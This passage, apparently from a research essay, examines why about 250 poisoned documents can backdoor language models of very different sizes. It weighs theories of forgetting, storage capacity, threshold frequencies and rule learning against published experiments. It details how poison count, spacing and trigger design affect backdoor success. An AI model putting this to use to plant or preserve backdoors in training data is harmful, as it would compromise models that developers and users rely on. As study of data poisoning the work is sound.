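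Clean text that the model trained on before the poison also seems to make little difference. The three versions of Pythia that learned the German backdoor equally easily had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, so the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test with the learning rates that Pythia originally used at each point, the number of poisoned batches needed was again similar, though the earliest version gave noisier results. These tests measure only the effect of clean text that comes before all the poison, whereas in the main experiment most of the clean text came between poisoned batches.

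The fine-tuning results fit this view less well. With Llama-3.1-8B, 20 poisoned samples could implant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and more clean fine-tuning beforehand raised the number needed. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suspect that the clean examples moved the model's weights to a position from which the backdoor is harder to learn. If so, unrelated data can interfere with a backdoor before the model is trained on the trigger.

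### What clean training does to a finished backdoor

To test how well a backdoor lasts, Souly and colleagues trained the latest Pythia version on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean text for the remaining thousand or so batches. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly logarithmically with the number of clean batches. A thousand Pythia batches contain about 2.1 billion tokens, twice the average gap between poisoned documents in the 13B run.

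The slow decline fits the view, but success rate is a coarse measure of how much the model retains. If the link between trigger and behavior was much stronger than needed, it could weaken considerably before the success rate changed. The learning rate was also near its lowest point, which limits how much any text can change the model. In other runs with at least 1,700 clean steps, the speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but with no clear pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first and was still the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

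In fine-tuning, when the poisoned samples all came at the beginning, 100,000 subsequent clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. Those clean examples were harmless requests without the trigger, so they never contradicted the backdoor. Yet when the poisoned samples were mixed in at random, similar amounts of clean data barely changed the number needed. Regular exposures can apparently maintain a link between trigger and behavior that would fade if they stopped. Hubble examines the same question for memorized passages in its timing runs.

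Data that opposes the behavior weakens a backdoor much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The trigger's rarity did not protect the backdoor, because these examples trained the model against the response rather than against the link between trigger and response. Ordinary pretraining text may weaken the gibberish backdoor in a similar way, since nearly all of it trains the model to continue coherently.

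### How much forgetting the view can tolerate

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how sensitive the count is to forgetting. Suppose each exposure adds 1 to the strength of the backdoor, a share ρ of the accumulated strength survives each gap, and the backdoor works once its strength reaches 150. Just after the nth exposure the strength is

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1) = (1 − ρ^n) / (1 − ρ).

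This sum can never exceed 1/(1 − ρ), however many exposures follow.

| Share that survives each gap (ρ) | Exposures needed to reach 150 | Strength after 250 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 250 |
| 0.999 | about 163 | about 221 |
| 0.995 | about 277 | about 143 |
| 0.99 | never (the ceiling is 100) | about 92 |

For 250 exposures to be enough, the backdoor can lose no more than about 0.45% of its strength in each gap between exposures. These gaps averaged 48 million tokens for the 600M model and 1.04 billion for the 13B model. If both models forgot at the same rate per token, and the 600M model kept a fraction ρ of the backdoor's strength over its gap, the 13B model would keep only ρ^21.7 over its own. A ρ of 0.999 in the small model would become about 0.98 in the large one, which would lower the ceiling to less than 50, and the attack would fail.

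The experiment showed no such loss. The 13B model needed no more poisoned documents than the 600M model to learn the backdoor. In terms of the illustration, either both models forgot at most about 0.02% of the backdoor per 48 million tokens, or the larger model forgot more slowly. The first possibility is the view that only exposures count, and the second would mean that model size also matters.

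### Models forget facts that no other text contradicts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting between exposures in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They wrote 120 passages about invented people, places and institutions, inserted them into the continued pretraining of OLMo models with 1B and 7B parameters, and tracked the probability the models assigned to key phrases. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between repetitions.

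Each exposure produced a small jump in probability, followed by a decline. According to Chang and colleagues, a model learns a fact when these jumps accumulate faster than they fade. The 7B model lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of the accumulated gain with each tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure, whether the probe repeated the original sentence or reworded it. They describe this as power-law forgetting, which is fast at first and steadily slows. The Pythia backdoor eroded in the same way.

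Identical repetitions generally produced larger jumps than rewordings but also faster forgetting, and the two ended at a similar level. Poisoned documents share little except the trigger, so they resemble the rewordings, and that should help the backdoor last.

These findings count against the view. The models forgot the passages even though they described invented subjects, which hardly any other text could have contradicted. A rare cue with no direct competition evidently does not prevent forgetting. The 7B model also gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, which suggests that a is above zero for facts.

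Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold", a spacing beyond which a model never retains a fact because each gain disappears before the next exposure. No run placed exposures that far apart, so they estimated the threshold by extending their fitted lines to the point where none of the gain remains. The estimates ranged from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens for the 7B model, and from about 2 to 9 billion with batches one-sixteenth the size. Even the lowest estimate is longer than the gap of 1.04 billion tokens in the 13B poisoning run, so the threshold does not predict that the attack would fail.

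Below the threshold, however, the same lines still predict substantial dilution. If R is the share of a gain that remains after t further tokens, then

R(t) = k × log₁₀(τ / t),

where k is the rate of forgetting and τ is the estimated point of complete loss. For reworded passages, tested with sentences taken from the originals, the values partway through pretraining were k = 0.21 and τ ≈ 234 billion tokens in the 7B model, and k = 0.26 and τ ≈ 13 billion in the 1B model. The table adds up what would remain of 250 exposures, on the assumption that each adds 1 and fades independently along this line.

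| Forgetting rate from | Total left, gaps of 48 million tokens | Total left, gaps of 1.04 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | about 30 | about 1 |
| OLMo 7B | about 90 | about 20 |

At either size, longer gaps greatly reduce the total. But the smaller model with short gaps and the larger one with long gaps end fairly close, at 30 and 20, before allowing for the larger gain per exposure in the 7B model. The comparison is rough because it extends the lines far beyond the tokens over which Chang and colleagues measured them. With other probes or a later point in pretraining, the larger model ends with anything from a fifth to four-fifths of the smaller one's total. In every case, the loss is smaller when size grows along with spacing than when spacing grows alone. If models forgot backdoors as they forget facts, the fixed count would therefore reflect larger size offsetting longer gaps,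 with b well above zero.

### Forgetting that slows in proportion to model size

Newer work on test contamination, the accidental inclusion of test questions in training data, suggests the same conclusion. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions in the training data and compared the models' accuracy on them with their accuracy on similar unseen questions. They varied model size, data and repetitions separately, which the main poisoning comparison did not do.

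Model size and the amount of training data both strongly affected how much repetition helped. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four repetitions raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a 124M model and by 20 points in a 1.6B model. In 124M models, 12 repetitions raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data but made no detectable difference at 15 times that amount. When size and data grew together in the Chinchilla ratio, the benefit of 12 repetitions was 15 points at 124M, 25 at 350M, 32 at 774M and 30 at 1.6B. A fixed number of repetitions was thus at least as effective in the larger models as in the smallest, although more data alone could remove any detectable benefit.

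The researchers traced the loss to forgetting. They inserted questions into one early stretch of a 124M model's training, then continued with new text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of data, the model had lost all measurable benefit, even from questions it had seen 144 times. When they had the model reread the same 100 million tokens, the benefit leveled off above zero. This may explain the forgetting baseline that Tirumala and colleagues found, since their models also reread their data. In pretraining on mostly new text, a backdoor may fade completely.

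Questions spread evenly through training left a stronger trace than questions concentrated near the beginning or the end. Evenly spread poison also worked best in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Spacing therefore does more than give the model time to forget, so the illustration above, in which a gap can only cause loss, may be too pessimistic about the attacker's chances.

Some forgetting happens without any competing text. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and so shrinks the direct contribution of old updates. With learning rate γ and weight decay λ, the share left after a series of steps is the product of each step's factor (1 − γλ), which plays the same role as ρ. Suppose γ is 0.0001, λ is 0.1 and a batch holds about two million tokens. A gap of 1.04 billion tokens then takes about 500 steps and leaves a share of 0.995,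 slightly too low for 250 exposures in the illustration. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot contaminated questions faster than this calculation implies. A smaller learning rate slows the decay, and larger batches mean fewer steps for the same text. Developers often make both changes as models grow, so a larger model may forget less per token partly because of its training settings.

The most suggestive result comes from a comparison of two OLMo models. Bordt and colleagues showed each model every question from four benchmarks four times, then continued pretraining on clean text. The 7B model gained 17 points on average but lost 87% of that improvement within 25,000 steps. The 1B model forgot faster. Its curve matched the 7B model's when stretched by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of their parameter counts, so the larger model needed about 5.9 times as much text to forget.

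If this proportionality holds for backdoors, it explains the cancellation, which the faster-memorization view did not. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text between poisoned documents grows in proportion to model size, and so would the amount of text needed to forget them. Models of every size would then forget the same share of what they had learned between exposures, and the required count would stay the same however strong forgetting was. If model size were fixed, however, a larger training set would lengthen the gaps without slowing the forgetting, so the required count would rise, whereas the view that only exposures count predicts no rise.

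The evidence for proportionality comes from one pair of models and from benchmark questions, which share most of their vocabulary and subject matter with ordinary text. Bordt and colleagues caution that models may forget random strings and other uniquely identifiable material differently. A trigger is much more like a random string than a benchmark question, so their result may not apply to backdoors.

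## The view that relative frequency and model capacity decide what is learned

If forgetting slows in proportion to model size, the required count stays constant only because developers enlarge the model and its training set together. A theory of limited storage leads to a similar conclusion. In this theory, a rare association competes with everything else in the training text for the model's capacity. Whether the model learns the association depends on its relative frequency, or share of the training data, and a larger model can learn associations that make up a smaller share.

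On this view, the number 250 has no significance of its own. As the models grew, the poison's share of the data shrank, but the share a model needed shrank by a similar factor. In the formula for the required count, b is exactly 1, as in the old percentage assumption, and a is slightly above 1.

### How much a model can store

The theory assumes that the most information a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. Researchers measure this limit in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

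Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models can store. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing each birth date, university and employer at random so that a model could know these facts only by storing them. They trained GPT-2 models only on these biographies and used the remaining prediction error to calculate how much information each model had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1M to 500M parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

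Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure by training models of 100K to 20M parameters on random strings of tokens. As they enlarged the training set, the information stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted their method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the material and the training, but capacity grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters in all three studies and in the random-sequence experiments of Nguyen and colleagues.

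The 600M model in the poisoning experiment had far more capacity than a backdoor needs. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 1.2 billion bits, while the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents would contain only about 7 million bits even if they were all random. The theory is that a backdoor competes for that capacity with ordinary text, which always offers more patterns to learn. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than they could store, the models memorized less about individual passages and learned more general patterns. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge crowds out random facts, leaving them a budget orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count.

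Morris and colleagues also tested how well an observer can tell from a model's predictions whether a particular passage was in its training data. In their formula, success depends only on the ratio of model capacity to dataset size, so it stays constant when both grow in proportion. The formula predicts a score barely above chance for a 125M model trained on 13.6 million passages and for a 1.5B model trained on 170.7 million, which is roughly the same number of passages per parameter. The measured scores for both models were within two percentage points of the prediction. The result applies to average passages, not repeated ones, but this view proposes the same kind of relationship for backdoors.

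### A threshold in mixed training data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied what happens when random facts compete with ordinary text. They trained Pythia-architecture models with 14M to 6.9B parameters on a mix of synthetic biographies and web pages. The wording and order of the sentences varied each time a biography appeared. They counted a fact as memorized if the model completed a sentence about the person with exactly the right value. Random guessing would do this about 0.4% of the time.

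In one set of runs, 70M-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. Only the biographies' share of the data varied.

| Biographies as a share of the data | Approximate exposures per biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

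Exposures and share rise together in these runs, so either could explain the jump. To separate them, the researchers kept the share at 20% and trained the 70M model sixteen times as long. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing. It had enough capacity, since the biographies contain about 15 million bits apart from the names, and a 70M model could hold 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

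A 410M model trained on data that was 20% biographies, 1.28 million of them, recalled almost nothing, even after four times the usual training and about 200 exposures to each biography. Gu and colleagues then discarded some of the biographies and repeated the others more often, keeping the total share at 20%. When they kept 56% of the biographies, each appeared about 90 times in 32 billion tokens, and accuracy rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each appeared about 80 times, and accuracy was about 1%. The model recalled more after 90 exposures at one every 360 million tokens than after 200 at one every 640 million, so the number of exposures alone does not determine recall, at least for biographies.

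Model size also had a threshold. With the share held fixed, recall stayed near zero as models grew, then jumped above 60%. Smaller shares required larger models before recall jumped. The threshold in the share also appeared in 2.8B and 6.9B models trained briefly on smaller sets of biographies.

Models showed the same kind of threshold when learning to calculate the slope of a line through two points. They had seen under 5% of the possible problems, so they had to learn the procedure rather than memorize the answers. A backdoor could therefore have a threshold frequency whether the model learns it as a fact or as a rule.

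### Why the threshold falls as models grow

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Training lowers the model's average prediction error, or loss, and an ideal learner would use its capacity where doing so lowers the loss most.

Suppose a fact appears in a fraction f of the training examples. Storing one bit of information about it saves one bit of loss each time it appears, which lowers the average loss by f bits per example. A fact that contains more information takes more capacity to store and saves proportionally more loss, so each stored bit still lowers the average by f.

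Ordinary text offers diminishing returns. The loss on web text in a model with N parameters is roughly

L(N) = C + A × N^(−α),

where C is the loss that would remain in an unlimited model, A sets the scale and α describes how quickly the loss falls with size. Capacity is proportional to N, so N can stand for it here. The value of a little extra capacity is the slope of this curve:

−dL/dN = α × A × N^(−(α+1)).

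Storing the fact is worthwhile only if f exceeds this value. The threshold frequency, below which a model of a given size does not learn the fact, therefore follows

f_threshold ∝ N^(−(α+1)).

The exponent includes a 1 because whether a fact is worth storing depends on the slope of the loss curve, not its height. Doubling a model's size lowers its loss only slightly but more than halves the benefit of adding further capacity for web text, so much rarer facts become worth storing.

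The derivation also explains the sudden jump. All the biographies in a run are equally common, so they all become worth storing at the same point. Gu and colleagues prove that an ideal learner below the critical size stores none of the facts, and that one with enough capacity beyond that size to hold the whole set stores all of them. The proof assumes that the facts and the web text share no information, and that training continues until the model uses its capacity as well as possible.

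### The measured slopes

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, made some groups much more common than others, and mixed them with web text so that biographies made up 1% of the total. For each model size, they defined the threshold as the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%. On logarithmic axes, the threshold fell with model size along a line with a slope of 1.152. They also fitted the loss curve for the same web text and obtained α ≈ 0.283, which predicts a slope of 1.283. The two slopes are reasonably close, and both are above 1, as the theory requires.

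They then looked for the same pattern in published models, using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions drawn from the Wikidata database. Nobody knows exactly how often each fact occurs in these models' training data, so they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page as a substitute. For each model, they estimated the popularity above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as a power of model size in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, though the slope differed between families.

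A wider comparison of 30 models followed a similar line, but loosely. The researchers used that line to estimate the size of GPT-4 and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The comparison supports a threshold that falls with model size, but it is too imprecise to confirm an exponent of 1.283.

The threshold may also be less sharp outside such controlled mixtures. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes a model's chance of recalling a fact as a smooth function of the fact's frequency and suggests that a step function may fit poorly. Gu and colleagues expect a less visible jump in varied collections such as Wikipedia, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

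### From threshold frequency to required count

Gu and colleagues did not apply their law to poisoning, so the calculation that follows is an extension of their theory and not a result of theirs. If a backdoor works only when the poisoned documents exceed a threshold frequency, the required count is that frequency multiplied by the size of the training set:

n* = f_threshold × D ∝ N^(−(α+1)) × D.

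Under the Chinchilla rule D is proportional to N, which leaves

n* ∝ N^(−α).

Almost all the effect of model size cancels, leaving a weak decline. This is a second possible reason, besides slower forgetting, for size and data to have effects of similar strength. The next table starts from a required count of 250 at 600M, the highest count the experiment allows, and applies the measured and predicted slopes.

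| Model size | Required count with slope 1.152 | Required count with slope 1.283 |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | 250 | 250 |
| 2B | 208 | 178 |
| 7B | 172 | 125 |
| 13B | 157 | 105 |

Every value lies between 100 and 250, so an experiment that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents would have produced the reported result and could hardly have distinguished this decline from no change. The decline also agrees with Anthropic's curves, in which the larger models began to respond after somewhat fewer poisoned documents.

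The fit leaves little room for error, however. Because the attack with 100 documents failed on the 13B model, the 600M model must have needed at least 160 documents under the measured slope and at least 239 under the predicted one. A slightly larger α would not fit the results. With the exponent of about 0.35 from the Chinchilla loss formula, the 13B model would need at most 85 documents, so the attack with 100 should have worked.

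### Changing the data while the model stays the same size

The theory makes a much bolder prediction for a model of fixed size, namely that doubling the training data doubles the required count.

Souly and colleagues also trained 600M and 2B models on half and double the data, a fourfold difference. With half the data, 100 documents were not enough. If the required count grew in proportion to the data, more than 400 would have been needed with double the data, but 250 were enough. These runs imply that b is at most about 0.66. Combined with the main comparison, they also imply that a is below about 1, while the theory predicts a value between 1.15 and 1.28.

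In the continued-pretraining runs, too, attack success hardly depended on the poison rate over a fiftyfold range. Backdoors therefore do not follow the simple form of the theory, even though the Hubble experiments found that memorization of a passage weakens as its share of the data falls. Dilution may still have some effect, but the required number of poisoned examples does not rise in full proportion to the data.

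### How a backdoor differs from a biography

One reason for the difference may be how little a model must store to learn a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' models had to learn separate facts about hundreds of thousands of people, while a backdoor is a single association. In their theory, the threshold depends on the loss saved per bit stored. Being small does not by itself lower an item's threshold, because small items usually save little loss. Storing one bit of a biographical fact saves one bit of loss at each exposure. Storing a backdoor's single link may improve the prediction of many tokens, at least until the gibberish itself makes the next tokens predictable. The link could then be worth storing at a much lower frequency than a biography, though nobody appears to have measured how much lower.

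The trigger may also help a model learn the backdoor, much as unique identifiers sped up memorization for Tirumala and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on useful biographies mixed with junk. The junk made up seven-eighths of the tokens and was drawn from biographies of a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models stored about 20 times less about them than without the junk. When every useful biography began with a special token, the reduction was only twofold. If a trigger works the same way, clean text may dilute a backdoor far less than it dilutes unmarked facts.

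The same experiments show that other text can slow learning without taking up capacity. The junk biographies were too rare for a model to learn, and the penalty they caused shrank from 20-fold at 100 exposures to 1.3-fold at 1,000. By contrast, 3,000 exposures did not help the 70M models of Gu and colleagues, whose other data was web text with useful structure. A model can fail to learn a rare association either because it has not yet seen it often enough or because other patterns are permanently worth more of its capacity, and the theory covers only the second case.

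### How much training the theory assumes

The models in the poisoning experiment had probably not trained long enough to be in that second case. A rough extrapolation supports this. The 410M model of Gu and colleagues learned biographies that appeared once every 360 million tokens. If the frequency threshold falls with model size at either of their two slopes, a biography just above it would appear about 20 times in the 600M poisoned model's training data and about 9 to 13 times in the 13B model's. The backdoor failed at both sizes even with 100 poisoned documents. The poison's share of the data was therefore already high enough, and the models needed more exposures, unless a backdoor has a much higher threshold than a biography, which seems unlikely for such a simple behavior.

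The extrapolation spans a large difference in model size. Most of the controlled runs used models of 410M parameters or fewer, and the 6.9B model trained on only 1 billion tokens, less than 1% of the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Most experiments also did not use several random seeds, because repeating each run was too expensive. A small change in the slope affects the prediction much more for a model thirty times as large than for one twice as large.

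*Effective Frontiers* (2026) analyzes the opposite assumption, that a model learns a pattern once it has appeared m times, whatever its share of the data. A larger m delays the learning of rare patterns but does not change the exponent that relates loss to dataset size. The familiar scaling laws for loss are therefore compatible with both a fixed count and a threshold frequency.

Both conditions could apply at once. A model might need at least m exposures to form an association and a high enough frequency to keep it, in which case

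n* = the larger of m and f_threshold × D.

With about 20 tokens per parameter, m would set the required count, and the count would stay level for reasons unrelated to capacity. With much longer training, the frequency condition would set it instead. If a backdoor had the same threshold as a biography, 250 poisoned documents would become too few for a 410M model after about 90 billion tokens, or 220 per parameter. Developers now train most models of that size on far more text.

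## The view that the model learns a general rule and does not store examples

If a model needs some minimum number of exposures to form an association, an explanation of the fixed count must show why that number is similar for small and large models. One possible explanation is that the model infers a general rule from the poisoned documents, such as writing gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The number of documents it needs would then depend mainly on how complicated the rule is. A larger model or more unrelated text doesn't make the rule more complicated, so a and b could both be close to zero.

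### What a backdoor must do with a new prompt

A memorized text has one correct continuation, but many backdoors have no fixed output. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, a model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned examples, a short phrase comes before the question, and the model agrees with the user's suggestion. A working backdoor makes the model agree on nearly all triggered test prompts. A stored answer could not produce this behavior, because the output depends on what the user suggests in each prompt.

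The gibberish backdoor is simpler because the response need not depend on the prompt, but it too must work after unfamiliar text.

### Memorizing one element of a text

Some researchers describe this kind of learning as memorization too. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between memorizing a whole training example and memorizing an element that many examples share, such as a word, a phrase, a grammatical structure or a writing style. A model has memorized a trigger element to degree β if adding the element to an input makes the model output the attacker's label with probability at least β. This must hold for every input that lacks the element and does not already receive that label.

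A backdoor is "element-wise memorization" by this definition, but the definition covers every input to which someone might add the trigger, so it also describes a rule. The disagreement between the two views is therefore partly about terminology. The model may store the trigger while generalizing over the rest of the prompt.

The main theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns an element's duplication frequency,

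Q(e) = (training examples that contain e) / (all training examples).

The theorem's upper bound on the model's error on unseen triggered texts falls as the trigger becomes more frequent. Read literally, this is a claim about the poison rate. Adding clean examples lowers the trigger's frequency, so the theorem as stated gives no reason to expect a fixed number of poisoned examples to be enough as the dataset grows.

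The proof, however, uses the absolute number of poisoned examples, n. It treats them as random draws from all texts that contain the trigger, and it treats training as a choice among d possible models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new triggered texts < error on poisoned training examples + √((ln d + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The amount of clean data does not appear. In a dataset of fixed size, n and Q rise together, so it doesn't matter which one is used. When the dataset grows, the versions based on n and Q make different predictions, and the proof supports only the one based on n.

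The accompanying experiment cannot be used to distinguish between them because it uses a single dataset size. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on 6,920 examples to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With 25 or fewer poisoned examples, the attack succeeded less than half the time. In a separate test with a poison rate of 0.85%, or about 59 examples, it succeeded 89% of the time. Most of the work concerns classifiers like this one, which choose from a few labels. The researchers also tested one text-generating model, Alpaca 7B, and the attack succeeded 44.5% of the time at a poison rate of 1%.

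### How many examples single out a rule

The inequality shows how a fixed count could arise. The last term is the possible gap between a model's error on the poisoned examples and its error on new triggered text. For a given gap, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. If δ is 5%, the largest allowed gap is 0.2, and training in effect chooses among a limited set of simple rules, then 100 examples are enough for about 150 candidate rules and 250 for about 24 million. If small and large models choose among similar sets of rules, the same count would be enough for both.

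The guarantee requires far more poisoned examples if d includes every possible setting of the model's parameters. With 16 bits per parameter, a 600M model has 2 to the power of 9.6 billion settings, so the same guarantee would require about 83 billion poisoned examples. A 13B model would need about 21.7 times as many. The view can therefore explain a count of 250 only if training strongly favors simple rules, which the proof doesn't establish.

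The inequality also takes the error on the poisoned training examples as given, and dilution could increase that error. If a model forgets the trigger between exposures, it will perform badly on the poisoned documents, and the backdoor will fail even if the gap is small. The argument therefore explains why a model that has learned its poisoned examples can apply them to new text, but not how it learns them among billions of tokens of other text.

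### Room for an extra rule

In related theoretical work, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) examines when a model can follow an extra rule without making mistakes on ordinary data. The learner chooses, from a fixed class of classifiers, one that makes no errors on its training data. Manoj and Blum define the class's memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the learner could label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. Despite its name, this capacity measures room for additional rules, not for stored examples.

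Suppose a linear classifier's ordinary inputs all lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The classifier divides the space with a plane, and rotating that plane about the line where it crosses the sheet changes no ordinary prediction. The rotation can, however, change the predictions for inputs that a trigger moves off the sheet. More generally, if the data occupy s of d dimensions, the classifier can hold at least d − s extra rules. If the data fill a solid region of the space, any backdoor in such a classifier would reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

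Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible only if there is room for at least one rule about triggered inputs, and that such room is also enough. A sufficient number of poisoned examples is on the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

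The number of poisoned examples needed again does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poison can be a vanishingly small share of the total. The learner is assumed to fit every training example, so more clean examples can rule out some classifiers but never allow an error on a poisoned example.

The formula is less helpful about model size, because the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, and the sufficient count grows with it. This does not contradict the experiments, since a smaller count may also be enough. A more serious problem is the assumption that the learner makes no training errors. Language models do make them, and the 70M models of Gu and colleagues failed to learn biographies that they had the capacity to store. A language model could likewise fail to learn a backdoor that it has the capacity to store.

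### The trigger as a strong feature

Whether a model learns a rule also depends on how useful the rule is for prediction. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger may be an ordinary feature of the data in this respect. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in an image dataset, and the resulting classifier tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. Some features act as triggers without any poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a standard classifier label it "tennis ball". In text, Wang and colleagues' detection method similarly flagged three common insults that nobody had planted as triggers.

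To measure a feature's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues define g(k) as the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training data contain exactly k such examples. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled pictures, after adding a colored square to 1% of the images and changing their labels. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The response to the square grew steadily with the number of poisoned images, while the output on clean images did not change.

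With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contained about 1,250 poisoned ones, and adding more made almost no difference. When the researchers trained on a random 30% instead, which contained about 750 poisoned images, adding more had a clear effect again. The average poison rate was 5% in both cases, so the rate alone cannot explain the difference. But the smaller training sets also had fewer clean images, so the comparison does not isolate the poison count.

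Image models also tend to learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) found that the training images with the lowest error were mostly poisoned, as one would expect if the trigger is a simple and reliable cue, although some clean images had equally low error. But they used a poison rate of 10%, thousands of times higher than in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Strong features help explain why a few hundred examples might be enough, but not why the number should stay the same as the clean data grow.

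### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

Seddik and Seddik address this question with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their ordinary data form two classes, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points, centered at μ and −μ. The attacker takes a share r of the first class, moves each point a distance s in the trigger's direction, and gives it the label of the second class. Here r is the poison rate within the first class and s is the strength of the trigger. A single neuron then classifies each input x by the sign of

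f(x) = w·x + (q/2)(u·x)² + h.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's distance along a direction u, so it can act as a detector. Training adjusts w, q and the constant h to minimize the average squared error.

In the version without feature learning, q is zero and the neuron can respond to poison only by tilting w. The tilt is proportional to r × s. A triggered input lies a distance s along the trigger's direction, so the tilt changes its score by an amount proportional to r × s². If the poison becomes rarer, the attack needs a stronger trigger:

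s ∝ r^(−1/2).

With feature learning, u points along the trigger's direction, after an adjustment for the noise in the data. Training then gives the detector a weight q proportional to r × s². The detector multiplies this weight by the squared distance, so its effect on a triggered input is proportional to r × s⁴, and

s ∝ r^(−1/4).

If the poison rate is 100 times lower, the trigger must be 10 times stronger without feature learning but only about 3.2 times stronger with it.

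The neuron cannot store individual examples, so a backdoor evidently does not require stored examples. The neuron also generalizes beyond the poisoned examples, none of which shows a large shift in the opposite direction. It responds to such a shift because the detector squares the distance.

In the main analysis, Seddik and Seddik set the direction u by hand. As a check, they trained u along with the other parameters. The learned direction's overlap with the trigger, where 1 means perfect alignment, was 0.95 when the trigger was 4 times the size of the noise and 0.64 when it was 16 times the size. This check used a poison rate of 10%, so it doesn't show whether training would find the right direction when the poison makes up only a few millionths of the data.

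The poison barely affects clean accuracy in this model. It makes one class slightly easier to classify and the other harder by the same amount, so the average changes only in proportion to r². Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that in a broad class of smooth models, poison likewise increases the error on clean data in proportion to the square of the poison rate. But when they pretrained language models, they measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. They used larger amounts of poison and did not test backdoors, so their result concerns only the damage to clean performance.

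Seddik and Seddik tested their two laws on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image collections, with poison rates from 1% to 36%. For each rate, they searched for the weakest trigger that succeeded 60% or 90% of the time. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without it. On handwritten digits with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. The agreement with the laws is partly a result of the setup, because the researchers drew the training points from Gaussian clouds fitted to the images. They also tested neural networks, and those that learned features again needed weaker triggers than those with fixed features.

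### From trigger strength to poison count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the fixed count in language models, but their theory assumes unlimited data and uses a poisoning rate rather than a count. One can apply it to the pretraining experiments by keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed and letting the rate fall as the clean data grow. The last column of the table instead shows how many more poisoned examples the attack needs if the trigger stays the same.

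| Growth in training data | Increase in trigger strength, no feature learning | Increase in trigger strength, feature learning | Increase in poison count with the same trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 21.7-fold | 4.7 times | 2.2 times | 21.7 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |

Feature learning reduces the extra trigger strength needed, but it does not remove dilution. With the trigger unchanged, success depends only on the poison rate in both versions. Feature learning lowers the rate an attacker needs, but the required number of poisoned examples still grows in proportion to the data, so b is 1, as in the old percentage assumption.

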